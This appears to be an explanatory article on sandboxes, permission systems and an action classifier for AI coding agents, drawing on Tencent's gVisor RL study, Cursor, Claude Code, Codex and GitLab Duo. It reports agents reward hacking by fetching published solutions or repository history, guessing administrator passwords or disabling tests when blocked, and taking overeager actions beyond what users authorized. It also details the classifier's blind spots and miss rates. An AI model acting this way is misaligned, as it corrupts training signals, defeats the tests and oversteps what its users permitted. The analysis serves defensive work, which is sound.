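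Blocking too much for five days seems defensible when an attack is public and most users have no patch. Docker has been more cautious with less urgent restrictions. In January 2023 it withdrew a block on a type of connection between containers and the software that manages virtual machines. It called the block "favorable from a security standpoint" but wanted to protect users whose programs depended on the old behaviour. It restored the block in a later version. Docker was still fixing problems caused by its restrictions in November 2026, when it corrected an AppArmor profile that, on some hosts such as those running recent versions of Ubuntu, had prevented processes in the same container from sending each other signals.

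### 74,379 paired runs

gVisor has a larger compatibility problem than a filter because it has to reproduce the behaviour of Linux, including details that nobody wrote down. gVisor's *Applications* admits that "The only real way to know if it will work is to try". The Chinese technology company Tencent tried it on a large scale.

Tencent trains coding agents by reinforcement learning: a model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces the behaviour that led to success. The agents install libraries, edit code and run tests in real software projects, and Tencent starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for this work. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) explain in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that the company chose gVisor partly for cost. The main alternative, a small virtual machine for each sandbox, would have required whole physical servers, while gVisor can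 run inside ordinary rented machines.

The engineers ran 74,379 tasks from ten datasets under both gVisor and runc, which gives programs direct access to the Linux kernel. In two of the datasets, every task passed under runc, so the runs probably used solutions already known to be correct. If so, any failure came from the environment or the test, and comparing the gVisor and runc results helps to tell which.

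| Dataset | Tasks | Native Linux | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes | gVisor's final lead or deficit, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% | −2 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% | +49 |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% | −65 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 93.00% | 92.67% | 93.00% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Not Verified | 1,794 | 97.94% | 97.94% | 97.94% | 0 |
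| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 90.15% | 90.97% | 90.97% | +6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% | 0 |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% | +37 |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% | about +94 |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% | about −23 |
| All | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% | about +97 |

Before the fixes, gVisor passed about 1,190 fewer tasks than native Linux, and afterwards it passed about 97 more. A few software projects accounted for many of the failures, and fixing a single cause sometimes allowed hundreds more tasks to pass.

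These figures are misleading without the native runs as a baseline. Before the fixes, about 11,000 tasks failed under gVisor, compared with about 9,800 on native Linux. More than half of the native failures came from Multi-SWE-RL, where Tencent was still adapting its testing system.

Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to gVisor hardly reduces correctness. That is a fair description of the average, but failures that occur only on native Linux can offset failures that occur only under gVisor. The net difference is the number of tasks that pass only under gVisor minus the number that pass only on native Linux. A difference of 97 could therefore come from counts of 97 and 0, or from 1,097 and 1,000. In the second case, 1,000 tasks that passed on native Linux would have failed under gVisor.

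The engineers did not publish the two counts, but the results by dataset give a minimum. gVisor still trailed native Linux by 2 tasks in terminal-bench2, about 65 in Multi-SWE-RL and about 23 in SWE-smith, so at least about 90 tasks still passed on native Linux and failed under gVisor. In the total, gVisor's leads of about 186 tasks in four other datasets more than offset these failures. The true number of such failures is probably higher, because they can also be offset within a dataset. In SWE-rebench, the two systems were tied before the fixes, yet gVisor then gained about 94 passes. If the fixes caused this gain, about 94 tasks had been wrongly failing under gVisor despite the tie.

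Some of the gain may come from uneven retries. The table compares one native result per dataset with gVisor's results before and after the fixes. The engineers retried tasks in the core datasets to rule out chance failures, but they do not say whether they did so equally on both systems. If they reran mainly the tasks that had failed under gVisor, tests that fail at random had another chance to pass there but not on native Linux. This could explain part of gVisor's odd lead, since a sandbox has no obvious way to make correct software work better.

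The deficit of 65 tasks in Multi-SWE-RL is also more serious than its 0.9% share of the whole dataset suggests, because it is about 3.3% of the roughly 1,950 tasks that passed on native Linux. Tan and colleagues point out that the trouble with their testing system affected both sides equally, but a task that fails on both sides for that reason cannot reveal a fault in gVisor. In terminal-bench2 the deficit is 2.2%, but that is only two tasks, and chance could account for both.

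### Finding the cause of a difference

A paired comparison can show that results differ, but not why. Tencent found too many differences for engineers to examine by hand, so it gave thousands of them to AI coding agents, which read the logs and source code and proposed causes. Engineers reviewed more than 100 representative cases in depth. Some faults were in gVisor, and others were in the projects' own build programs and tests.

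One gVisor bug wasted processor time but would not have appeared in the table of passes and failures unless it made some other program too slow. Engineers noticed unusually high processor use across the cluster and traced it to tmux, a program that keeps command-line sessions open. In each agent's container, tmux was using 96.6% of a processor core, compared with almost nothing on native Linux. The cause was gVisor's version of poll, a system call that programs use to wait for activity on a list of files and connections. Each entry in the list has one field for the events to watch for and another for the events the kernel reports. Linux writes only to the second field, but gVisor also changed the first. As a result, a library that tmux relies on failed to remove closed connections from its list, and every later poll returned immediately with an error instead of waiting. Correcting the write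 brought tmux's processor use down to zero.

Another project, the file-synchronization program syncthing, exposed two gaps in gVisor. gVisor had not implemented copy_file_range, a call that copies data between files, so 16 small tests failed. gVisor correctly returned ENOSYS, the error code for a missing call, but that helps only if the program has a fallback. According to gVisor's documentation, most language runtimes and libraries do look for alternatives when they read and write data, so many missing calls cause no trouble. The second gap was that gVisor, unlike Linux, did not notify programs watching a file when another program emptied it, so a test waiting for that notification timed out. Tencent's engineers fixed both gaps.

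#### A race that was already there

The Android version of the email program Thunderbird often failed to build under gVisor, with the message "Unable to delete directory". The build command ran a tool called Gradle to delete old files and run the tests, using up to eight workers that could handle different parts of the project at the same time. Sometimes one worker was deleting a directory while another was still writing to it. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order of two operations.

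When the engineers ran the same command seven times on native Linux, it failed five times, so gVisor did not create the fault. Tan and colleagues think gVisor's slower system calls made the collision more likely, but seven runs are too few to measure that effect. The native failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 95%, and the engineers give no rate for gVisor. Splitting the command in two, so that all the deleting finishes before any testing starts, solved the problem on both systems.

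Still, gVisor plausibly makes races more frequent, because it slows some operations more than others. gVisor (2021) published measurements from the Chinese payments company Ant in which intercepting a system call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, ordinary memory access has no added overhead. A worker doing calculations therefore runs at its usual speed while one working with files falls behind, and operations that almost always happened in a safe order may now happen in an unsafe one. The bug is in the build tool, but the developer first sees it after the move to the sandbox and will probably blame the sandbox. Any control that adds delay can have this effect.

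#### A test that fails a third of the time

A test in Jekyll, a program for building websites, failed under gVisor and passed on native Linux, but gVisor was not the cause. The test has a bug that makes it fail about a third of the time on any system. It needs a plugin for colouring program code but never loads it, so it passes only if another test has already loaded the plugin, and the testing software runs the tests in random order.

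A single run on each system is very weak evidence when a test fails a third of the time on both. The chance that it passes natively and fails under gVisor is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22%, and the chance of the opposite result is the same. The two systems therefore appear to differ in 44% of single comparisons, even though they behave identically. Repeating the native run solves this problem, because eight runs have a 96% chance of including at least one failure, which would show that the test fails without gVisor too.

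Tencent's engineers now always start by trying to reproduce a failure on native Linux. If it occurs there, they look at the test, the environment and possible races. If it occurs only under gVisor, they check for missing system calls and system files before looking for subtler differences. Tencent has contributed more than ten fixes to gVisor, which also help gVisor's other users, including people who use agents that run code on rented machines.

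### When a sandbox fault becomes a wrong reward

In ordinary use, a sandbox fault may waste a developer's afternoon, but in reinforcement learning it can also affect the model. After each attempt at a coding task, a program runs the project's tests and gives a reward, often 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. If the sandbox causes a correct solution to fail, the model receives 0 and training discourages what it did. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) note in *Avalon-M1* that popular training methods apply the result of an attempt to every token, or piece of text, that the model produced. A false 0 therefore counts against every useful step in a correct solution.

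Suppose that the tests wrongly fail a correct solution with probability e and wrongly pass an incorrect one with probability w. A correct solution then earns 1 − e on average and an incorrect one earns w, so the advantage of being correct is

G = 1 − e − w

Before the fixes, gVisor's net deficit was about 1.8% of the tasks that passed on native Linux. If errors occurred randomly at that rate and no incorrect solution passed, G would fall from 1 to about 0.98. Training would be slightly less efficient but would still push the model in the right direction.

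Tencent's failures were concentrated in a few projects, and some occurred on every run. If a sandbox fails every correct solution to a task, e is 1 and the model can learn nothing useful from that task. A fault that depends on how the model solves the problem may be worse. Before Tencent's fix, a solution that used copy_file_range could fail while one that copied data in an older way passed. Training on enough such tasks could teach a model to avoid that function, and it would probably keep avoiding it on machines where it works. Tencent has not reported whether this happened to its models.

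*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether there is a level of wrong rewards beyond which learning becomes unreliable or collapses. It cites earlier research in which systematic errors in the reward led a model to settle on a narrow range of outputs. This is another reason to worry more about a fault that always affects the same kind of solution than about the same number of scattered errors.

Developers can prevent some of these faults. KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists unstable environment feedback as an obstacle to training coding agents on long tasks. The team made its sandbox more reliable so that environment errors would corrupt fewer rewards. Before using a training environment, the team also checks that it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gives the same results on repeated runs, which should exclude many tests like Jekyll's. The team deliberately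 adds some faults, such as missing libraries and commands that fail briefly, so that the model learns to keep investigating after an error. Adding these faults is reasonable as long as the final reward is still correct.

Removing the controls would also corrupt the rewards, because the agent could obtain rewards it had not earned. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that before the developers added defences, a coding agent downloaded the published solution in 1.9% of cases and read the project's history, which can contain the answer, in between 4.6% and 20.5%. The developers then added a firewall and cut down the history. But some of the programs that grade solutions also needed network access, so the developers had to package everything those programs used in advance.

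*LEGO-RL* also recommends reporting a failed setup explicitly instead of giving a reward of zero. The training system can then discard or repeat the attempt. Docker's filter similarly failed to distinguish two cases when it used EPERM for both forbidden and unknown calls. Explicit reporting works when the system can detect the failed setup, such as when a project does not build. It would not have helped with syncthing's missing notification, because the sandbox started normally, the tests ran, and one of them timed out, as it might have with a bad solution. To catch a fault like that, engineers have to run a known correct solution both with and without the sandbox.

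## Sandboxes in coding agents that block commands or fail to start

Tencent's engineers could rerun a failed task on native Linux to find out whether gVisor was the cause. A coding agent on a developer's laptop has to work out mid-task whether its sandbox caused a failure, often from a single error message. If it guesses wrong, it may repeat a command that can never succeed, or give up on one that the user would have approved. If the sandbox doesn't start, the software has to either run commands without it (fail open) or refuse to run them (fail closed).

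### Repeated commands in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Without a sandbox, users either let the agent run any terminal command or approve commands one by one, and people who approve many soon stop reading them. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes the sandbox that Cursor introduced on macOS, Linux and Windows. Commands run freely inside it, and the agent asks for approval only when it needs access outside the sandbox, most often to the internet.

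On a Mac, Cursor generates the sandbox's rules from project and administrator settings, and the rules apply to every program a command starts. Among other things, they prevent changes to the editor's settings and to the hooks of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Git runs these scripts automatically, so an agent that could write one could later get code to run outside the sandbox. On Linux, Cursor combines a system-call filter with Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts access to files. On both systems, users can list files to keep from the agent.

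Ordinary development work often needs more than this. A command that runs a project's tests may also download a missing library, write to a cache in the user's home directory, or connect to a database on the same machine. Haugland notes that even basic build and test steps can need unexpected privileges, and that a naive sandbox would block those steps.

Cursor ran its internal benchmark with and without the sandbox and soon found that the agent often repeated a blocked command without asking for more permission. The terminal tool's description already explained the sandbox's limits, but the agent apparently didn't connect them with the error. Cursor then changed the tool's results to include the restriction responsible and, sometimes, a recommendation to ask for permission. Haugland reports that agents then recovered "far more gracefully" and that benchmark results improved significantly,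 but gives no figures.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured a similar problem by adding faults, such as a read-only source folder, to the environments of solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects. Each of eight models had 80 steps per task. When only outside help could fix the fault, the agents had seen enough to know this after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of the runs used all 80 steps. In about 4% of the runs, the agent tried something improper, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test, always after it had seen enough to know that it was stuck.

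Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up their budget fell to 6.7%, and the share with improper requests fell to 0.7%. The smallest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool, so the researchers tried something closer to Cursor's remedy. They added a monitor to the harness that looked for signs of a block, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. The monitor then added a reminder to review what work was still possible, along with a partly completed request for help that listed the errors. The share of blocked runs in which the model asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When it asked, a script repaired the environment and let it continue, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its results on tasks without a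 fault hardly changed.

Encouraging agents to ask for help can also make them give up too early. Some of the faults in the experiment cleared after two failed calls, but in ten runs, nine of them with GPT-5.6 Terra, an agent with the new tool submitted an empty solution instead of retrying. This seems a good reason to name a restriction only when the harness has evidence that the sandbox caused the error. A general instruction to ask for help after a failure would also apply when a server is briefly down.

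Commands can also stay blocked after the user approves them. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying* acknowledges that the agent did not always retry a command with full permissions after the user accepted it. The reply calls this frustrating, especially when uploading code with Git, and suggests switching back to the older terminal tool, where users approve commands in advance.

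### What a 40% fall in stops leaves out

According to Haugland, Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, which saves users hours of reviewing and approving commands. The unsandboxed agents still have an approval step, so the figure compares two security controls and doesn't show how much the sandbox disrupts agents compared with having neither. Only a third of requests on supported platforms use the sandbox, and Cursor doesn't explain whether the two groups had similar users and tasks.

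The figure also doesn't measure task completion. An agent has not stopped if it repeats a blocked command for half an hour, or if it works around the block and produces a wrong answer.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured task completion and cost for 12 agents, each a particular model in a particular harness, on 89 command-line tasks. Each agent tried every task three times without restrictions and three times under a strict policy that removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and limited network access to 205 approved domains. Under the policy, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 in its own harness had the smallest drop in completion rate but the largest rise in cost.

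Seven tasks were impossible under the policy because they required something it forbade. On the other 82, the runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The success rate fell by 7.4 points, but early stops rose by only 0.3, so counting early stops would have missed nearly all the damage. About three quarters of the loss appeared when only administrator rights were removed and the files and network were left open. Removing those rights is an ordinary precaution that many developers would not consider a sandbox.

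Even when an agent completes a task, the run can be much more expensive. The researchers ran one agent on two tasks, 100 times each with the policy and 100 times each without it. With the policy, the success rate on one task stayed at about 84%, but the median cost of a run nearly tripled. On the other task, the success rate fell from 90% to 29% and the cost also tripled. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code because the agent couldn't install it normally.

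These losses are probably larger than those in Cursor, because the agents in the experiment saw only an error when they hit a restriction, with no explanation of the policy and no way to ask for an exception. The experiment may be a closer match for an agent that works overnight with nobody to approve its requests.

### Commands that don't work in Claude Code's sandbox

The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets commands read most files, write inside the project folder and connect only to approved network addresses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Like Cursor's figure, this measures interruptions, not finished work. The two percentages are hard to compare because Cursor counted stops and Anthropic counted prompts.

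The sandbox is off until a user or administrator turns it on. Anthropic's current documentation has a long section on commands that work outside the sandbox but fail inside it.

| Command or tool | What goes wrong inside the sandbox | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Incompatible with the sandbox | Run the necessary Docker commands outside |
| Jest, which runs JavaScript tests | Can hang or fail because of the file-watching program Watchman | Tell Jest not to use Watchman |
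| The command-line tools of GitHub and Google Cloud, on a Mac | May fail to verify secure connections | Run them outside |
| Most database drivers | Cannot connect, even to an approved address | Run the command outside |
| Git over SSH (an encrypted login), on a Mac | Cannot log in to the sandbox's proxy | Switch to HTTPS, or run it outside |

The database failure is the most misleading. All network traffic from the sandbox has to go through a proxy, which checks the address against an allowlist. Tools that use the proxy work once the user has approved the address, and if the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code names the address in the command's result. But most database drivers try to connect directly, and the sandbox has no direct route to the network, so they fail with an error like "Network is unreachable" or "Could not resolve host". Like Docker's error code, these messages describe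 a different problem from the real one. A developer may respond by adding the address to the allowlist, which changes nothing because the driver never reaches the proxy.

Users can often solve a problem without leaving the sandbox by allowing one more folder or address. If that isn't enough, the agent can ask to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the request goes to the user or an automatic classifier for approval, or the command runs immediately. Approval of a type of command for normal use also covers running it outside the sandbox, which may surprise users. Administrators can turn off these retries.

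The excludedCommands setting lists commands that run outside the sandbox from the start, with the user's full access. It can undo much of the protection. For example, "docker compose" starts the programs listed in a file that is often in the project folder. If a user excludes that command, the agent can edit the file and then run the programs it lists outside the sandbox.

Claude Code limits this risk by matching excluded commands strictly, but that makes the exceptions less predictable. An excluded Docker command works when the agent runs it alone, but if the agent joins it to an unlisted command on a single line, the whole line stays in the sandbox and the Docker part fails. A script that calls Docker also stays in the sandbox. The model can write the commands for the same job differently from one run to the next, so a build may fail intermittently even though the settings and code haven't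 changed.

The sandbox can bring back some of the prompts it was meant to remove. On Linux, it protects settings files that don't exist yet by putting empty read-only files in their place while a command runs. If something kills the session before the sandbox removes these files, they remain and later sessions can't save to them. A user who chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" may then get the same question next time. Claude Code now has a diagnostic command that lists the leftover files.

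### How Codex handles a blocked command

OpenAI's Codex has similar defaults. On a developer's machine, commands can write only in the project folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox sets these limits, while a separate approval policy determines when Codex asks to cross them. Under the usual policy, Codex asks when it needs to. Under the "never" policy, it works within the limits without asking, so a necessary download fails. Users can have a second AI agent review the requests. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* specifies that if this review breaks down or times out, the command does not run.

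Codex first has to recognize that the sandbox caused the failure. A February 2026 change to its instructions, *Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures*, addressed a case in which it didn't. According to the developers' explanation, preserved in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex code, they had asked Codex to write a small Rust program and install one library. The sandbox blocked the download, and the error was "Could not resolve host". Codex could mistake this for a temporary network fault and stop without asking for permission. Under the new instructions, Codex should treat failed name lookups and downloads as likely effects of the sandbox and ask for permission.

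Cursor's agent persisted with a blocked command and Codex gave up on one, but both had misread why the command failed. Cursor's harness now tells the model which restriction applied, whereas OpenAI's instructions tell the model to suspect the sandbox. OpenAI's approach doesn't require the harness to know why a command failed, but the model will sometimes blame the sandbox wrongly, because a library server that is down produces the same error. The user then approves a retry that also fails. That wastes a minute, which is probably better than an agent that stops silently, though the developers' note gives no measurements and says only that Codex will be "more likely" to ask for approval.

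The products also differ in how much they block to prevent the same attack. Git keeps its hooks in a folder called .git, along with the project's history. Claude Code and Cursor protect the hooks and some settings in that folder, so an agent can still save a commit (a recorded set of changes). Codex makes the whole folder read-only by default, so an agent would need an exception to save a commit. The code editor Zed also blocks writes to the folder, and its agent can't request an exception, although it can request other permissions by stating what it needs and why. Zed's rule is the easiest to understand and the hardest for a tired user to override by approving a request, but it means a person has to do routine work that the agent could usually have done safely.

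According to OpenAI's account of how it uses Codex internally, Codex can run common harmless commands, such as viewing proposed code changes on GitHub, outside the sandbox without approval. This is reasonable if the list of commands is short and somebody maintains it. Doing without a sandbox has not worked well either. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes joining the Codex team in September 2025, when Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give Codex full access.

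### Cloud agents and work that quietly gets worse

Cursor also offers agents that run in the cloud, each on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. An agent on a laptop uses the tools, passwords and network connections its owner has already set up. For a cloud agent, someone has to recreate all of this, and Ma, in *What we’ve learned building cloud agents*, found it surprisingly hard to tell when something was missing. Often the agent's work got slightly worse without a crash or error message, and people tended to blame the model. Cursor repeatedly traced such declines to agents that lacked what they needed to do or check their work.

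A security control can keep tests from catching an agent's mistake. Suppose a project's tests need a key for a payment service, and a policy keeps the key from the agent. The agent writes its change and runs the tests. The payment tests are skipped because there is no key, and the other tests pass. The agent submits the change, and the reviewer sees ordinary-looking code and a successful test run. If the change contains a mistake in the payment code, nothing in the result points to the missing key.

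The cloud version of Codex deliberately makes secrets available only while it prepares the machine, and deletes them before the agent starts. The agent works offline by default. These measures protect the key from theft, but any check that needs the key has to happen elsewhere. A project could use a test account with no real money in it, or run the payment tests after the agent has finished.

*Permission Denied* describes a case in which a restriction led to work that looked finished but was not. In one statistics task, every agent installed the necessary software and calculated correct answers under the strict policy. An agent that checked its own answers would have seen nothing wrong, but every attempt failed because none of the agents had made the software available to other programs, and the grading program could not find it in a new session.

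Such losses can be hard to notice, but running a known correct solution under the same policy can help predict them. Before testing the agents, Davidovich and colleagues ran the standard solution to each task under the strict policy. It still worked for 50 of the 82 possible tasks, and on those the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32 it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company can run the same check on its own projects. If a known correct change fails in the agent's environment, or if some tests are skipped, the environment needs attention before anyone compares models.

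Ma points out that a user at a laptop can see when an agent is waiting for permission, but a cloud agent may wait for hours before anyone looks. If a request that takes ten seconds to approve arrives at midnight and the user returns at eight, the agent is held up for eight hours. Cursor therefore instructs its cloud agents to act more independently than its local ones. This avoids the wait but may hide the problem, because an agent that continues without a key it needs produces work that looks complete. Cursor wants its agents to report missing secrets and blocked connections, which would let them continue without concealing what they couldn't check.

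Agents don't yet reliably write complete requests for help. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, nearly every request named the obstacle and the help required, but 36% gave an incomplete description of what the agent had done and tested so far. Someone who receives an incomplete request can fix the permission but may have to repeat some of the agent's checks.

### When the sandbox cannot start

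Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Many of its users cannot judge whether a terminal command is safe, so Anthropic relied on a strong boundary instead of asking them to approve commands. In the first version, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. It could access only the folder the user chose and Claude's own settings folder, and the user's passwords stayed outside the virtual machine.

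If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and the agent couldn't help the user find the fault because it also ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic then moved the harness, including the agent loop, onto the user's ordinary system. The code the agent writes still runs in the virtual machine, under the same limits on files and network access. Claude can now reply and help with repairs while the virtual machine is down. Anthropic's hosted agent service, which also separates the harness from the sandbox, gained a similar benefit.

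Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal. But in the original design, no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception, so neither an attack nor a careless click could obtain one. With the loop outside the virtual machine, that protection depends on how carefully Anthropic writes the loop as well as on the virtual machine's isolation.

Anthropic gave up more protection with a second change, which moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine as well. These servers are add-on programs that connect an agent to other software. Inside the virtual machine, they broke when the machine's software changed, were hard to audit, and sometimes needed programs on the user's own system. They now run like any other software a user installs, without the virtual machine's limits, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

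GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that Duo, the company's agent service, instead runs tasks without protection by default when the sandbox can't start, and puts a warning in the job log. Duo's automated tasks, called flows, run as jobs on a server, normally inside the sandbox software that Anthropic developed for Claude Code and released publicly. The sandbox can't start if this software is missing from a customer's own container image or if the job lacks the system privileges to create the sandbox. The customer's network rules then stop applying too, so the flow can contact any address that the server can reach.

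A warning in a log is weak protection here, because people usually read logs after a job fails, and this job may well succeed. It may even run better than before because nothing blocks it. An administrator who has set up an allowlist has no obvious reason to suspect that it has no effect.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead of running without the sandbox, with an error message that the sandbox is required. Administrators can apply the setting to a whole group or installation, and individual projects cannot turn it off. But it only checks that the job contains the sandbox command. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls what that command does, so GitLab warns that the setting cannot guarantee isolation. GitLab also suggests a firewall outside the job, which would limit network access whether or not the sandbox starts.

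Failing open helps only if the software can detect that the sandbox isn't working. On June 3, 2026, Duo flows using the default setup could not start, and the fallback for a missing sandbox did not help because the sandbox was running as configured. According to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026), a recent change to the default configuration sent the flow's connection to GitLab through the sandbox's proxy. The connection used WebSocket, which keeps a two-way link open, but the proxy did not support it. The failure affected new projects and those that had kept the default settings, whenever the sandbox was active, until GitLab reversed the change.

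The products therefore respond quite differently when isolation is unavailable:

| Product | What happens if the sandbox cannot start |
|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, first version | Nothing works |
| Claude Cowork, later version | The agent can still talk to the user; its code still belongs in the virtual machine |
| GitLab Duo, default | The flow runs unprotected, with a warning in the log |
| GitLab Duo, sandbox required | The job fails with an explanation |
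| Claude Code, default | Commands run without the sandbox |
| Claude Code, sandbox required | The program exits at startup |

Cowork's later design gives up less than GitLab's default because it separates the conversation from the code. The user keeps the conversation, which can explain the fault, while the code, which could do harm, stays inside the sandbox. GitLab could not copy this completely, since a flow has no user waiting to talk to it and is of little use if it cannot run code. But GitLab could stop the flow and notify the person who started it, which is roughly what the new setting does.

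Claude Code also fails open by default, so the contrast is not simply between a strict company and a lenient one. That default is easier to defend when a developer is at the keyboard, because commands outside the sandbox normally go through the usual permission checks. It is much harder to defend for a Duo flow, which may read text from strangers and runs unattended. GitLab's default keeps flows running for customers whose images lack the necessary software, and requiring the sandbox without notice would stop all their flows at once. An administrator could search recent job logs for the warning, repair the affected images, and then require the sandbox.

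## An automatic check on every action in Claude Code

When Claude Code runs a command outside its sandbox, the user's permission settings still apply. Until March 2026, this usually meant that the user had to approve the command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default, but says the frequent approval requests prevent people from starting a large task and walking away.

Users also rarely refused. They accepted 93% of the prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high rate isn't alarming in itself. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they seem to read plans more carefully than commands. Anthropic calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions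 started in a mode that bypasses almost all permission checks, and nearly half of active terminal users had written rules that let Claude run practically any command without asking.

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether an action may run. It became the default for Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and later for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

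### What the classifier checks and what it sees

Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, apart from some protected files. The classifier checks most of what remains, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Anthropic exempts ordinary edits because checking them would slow down routine work and because people can review them later in the project's history. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because they would let almost anything bypass the classifier.

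The check has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, outputs a single yes-or-no token. Actions that pass the filter run. If the filter blocks an action, the model gets the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this slower review makes the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so few need the slower review.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page. The engineers tried including both, and the classifier did worse on their test of dangerous actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that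 users had plainly asked for.

Without the results, the classifier cannot always determine what an action is based on. If the user asks Claude to cancel a job and Claude cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that Claude Code collects itself. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives information on whether there is any.

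The default rules block force pushes (which overwrite a project's shared history), production deployments, and the deletion of things the agent did not create. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action, such as "force-push this branch", but not by making a general request like "clean up the repo".

### The March 2026 measurements

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions when it introduced auto mode.

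| Actions | Measure | After the fast filter | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting a branch that seemed to be in the way. The slower review checks only the actions that the fast filter flagged, so it can approve a safe action that was flagged by mistake but cannot catch a dangerous one that the filter missed. It therefore cuts false positives by a factor of about 20 but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

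The 17% is a rough estimate based on 9 misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The test set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The engineers also used this set to tune the fast filter, which probably makes its 6.6% look better than it would on new cases.

The false-positive rate is based on far more data, but all of it comes from one company. By the summer of 2026 almost everyone at Anthropic used auto mode, according to staff quoted by the software developer Willison. Refusals that annoy Anthropic's engineers are therefore likely to get fixed, while a company with unusual servers or deployment tools may get more refusals. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include the file reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among actions the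 classifier checks is higher than 0.4%.

### Refusing an action without ending the run

A 0.4% rate of wrongful refusals adds up over a long run. If refusals were independent across calls, a run of 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996^100), and a run of 200 calls a 55% chance. With the fast filter alone, a run of 100 calls would average between eight and nine wrongful refusals. If every refusal ended the run, auto mode would be impractical for long tasks.

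Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent as the result of the call. In the original design, the refusal included a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. The agent can usually recover from a wrongful refusal with one extra attempt. For instance, the classifier blocks a command to delete everything in a folder if the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value the classifier cannot see. The agent can look up the value and retry with the full path. In most sessions the agent now receives only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", which is less helpful than an explanation but still lets the agent tell a refusal from a broken network.

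Some blocks leave the agent no safe alternative, so after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about the action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes. Users cannot change either limit.

An unattended run may have nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on refusals. According to the current documentation, the refused action still doesn't happen, but the agent keeps working. Three mistaken refusals early in the night therefore no longer end an overnight job. However, the job may finish without a step it needed, and its owner has to notice what is missing.

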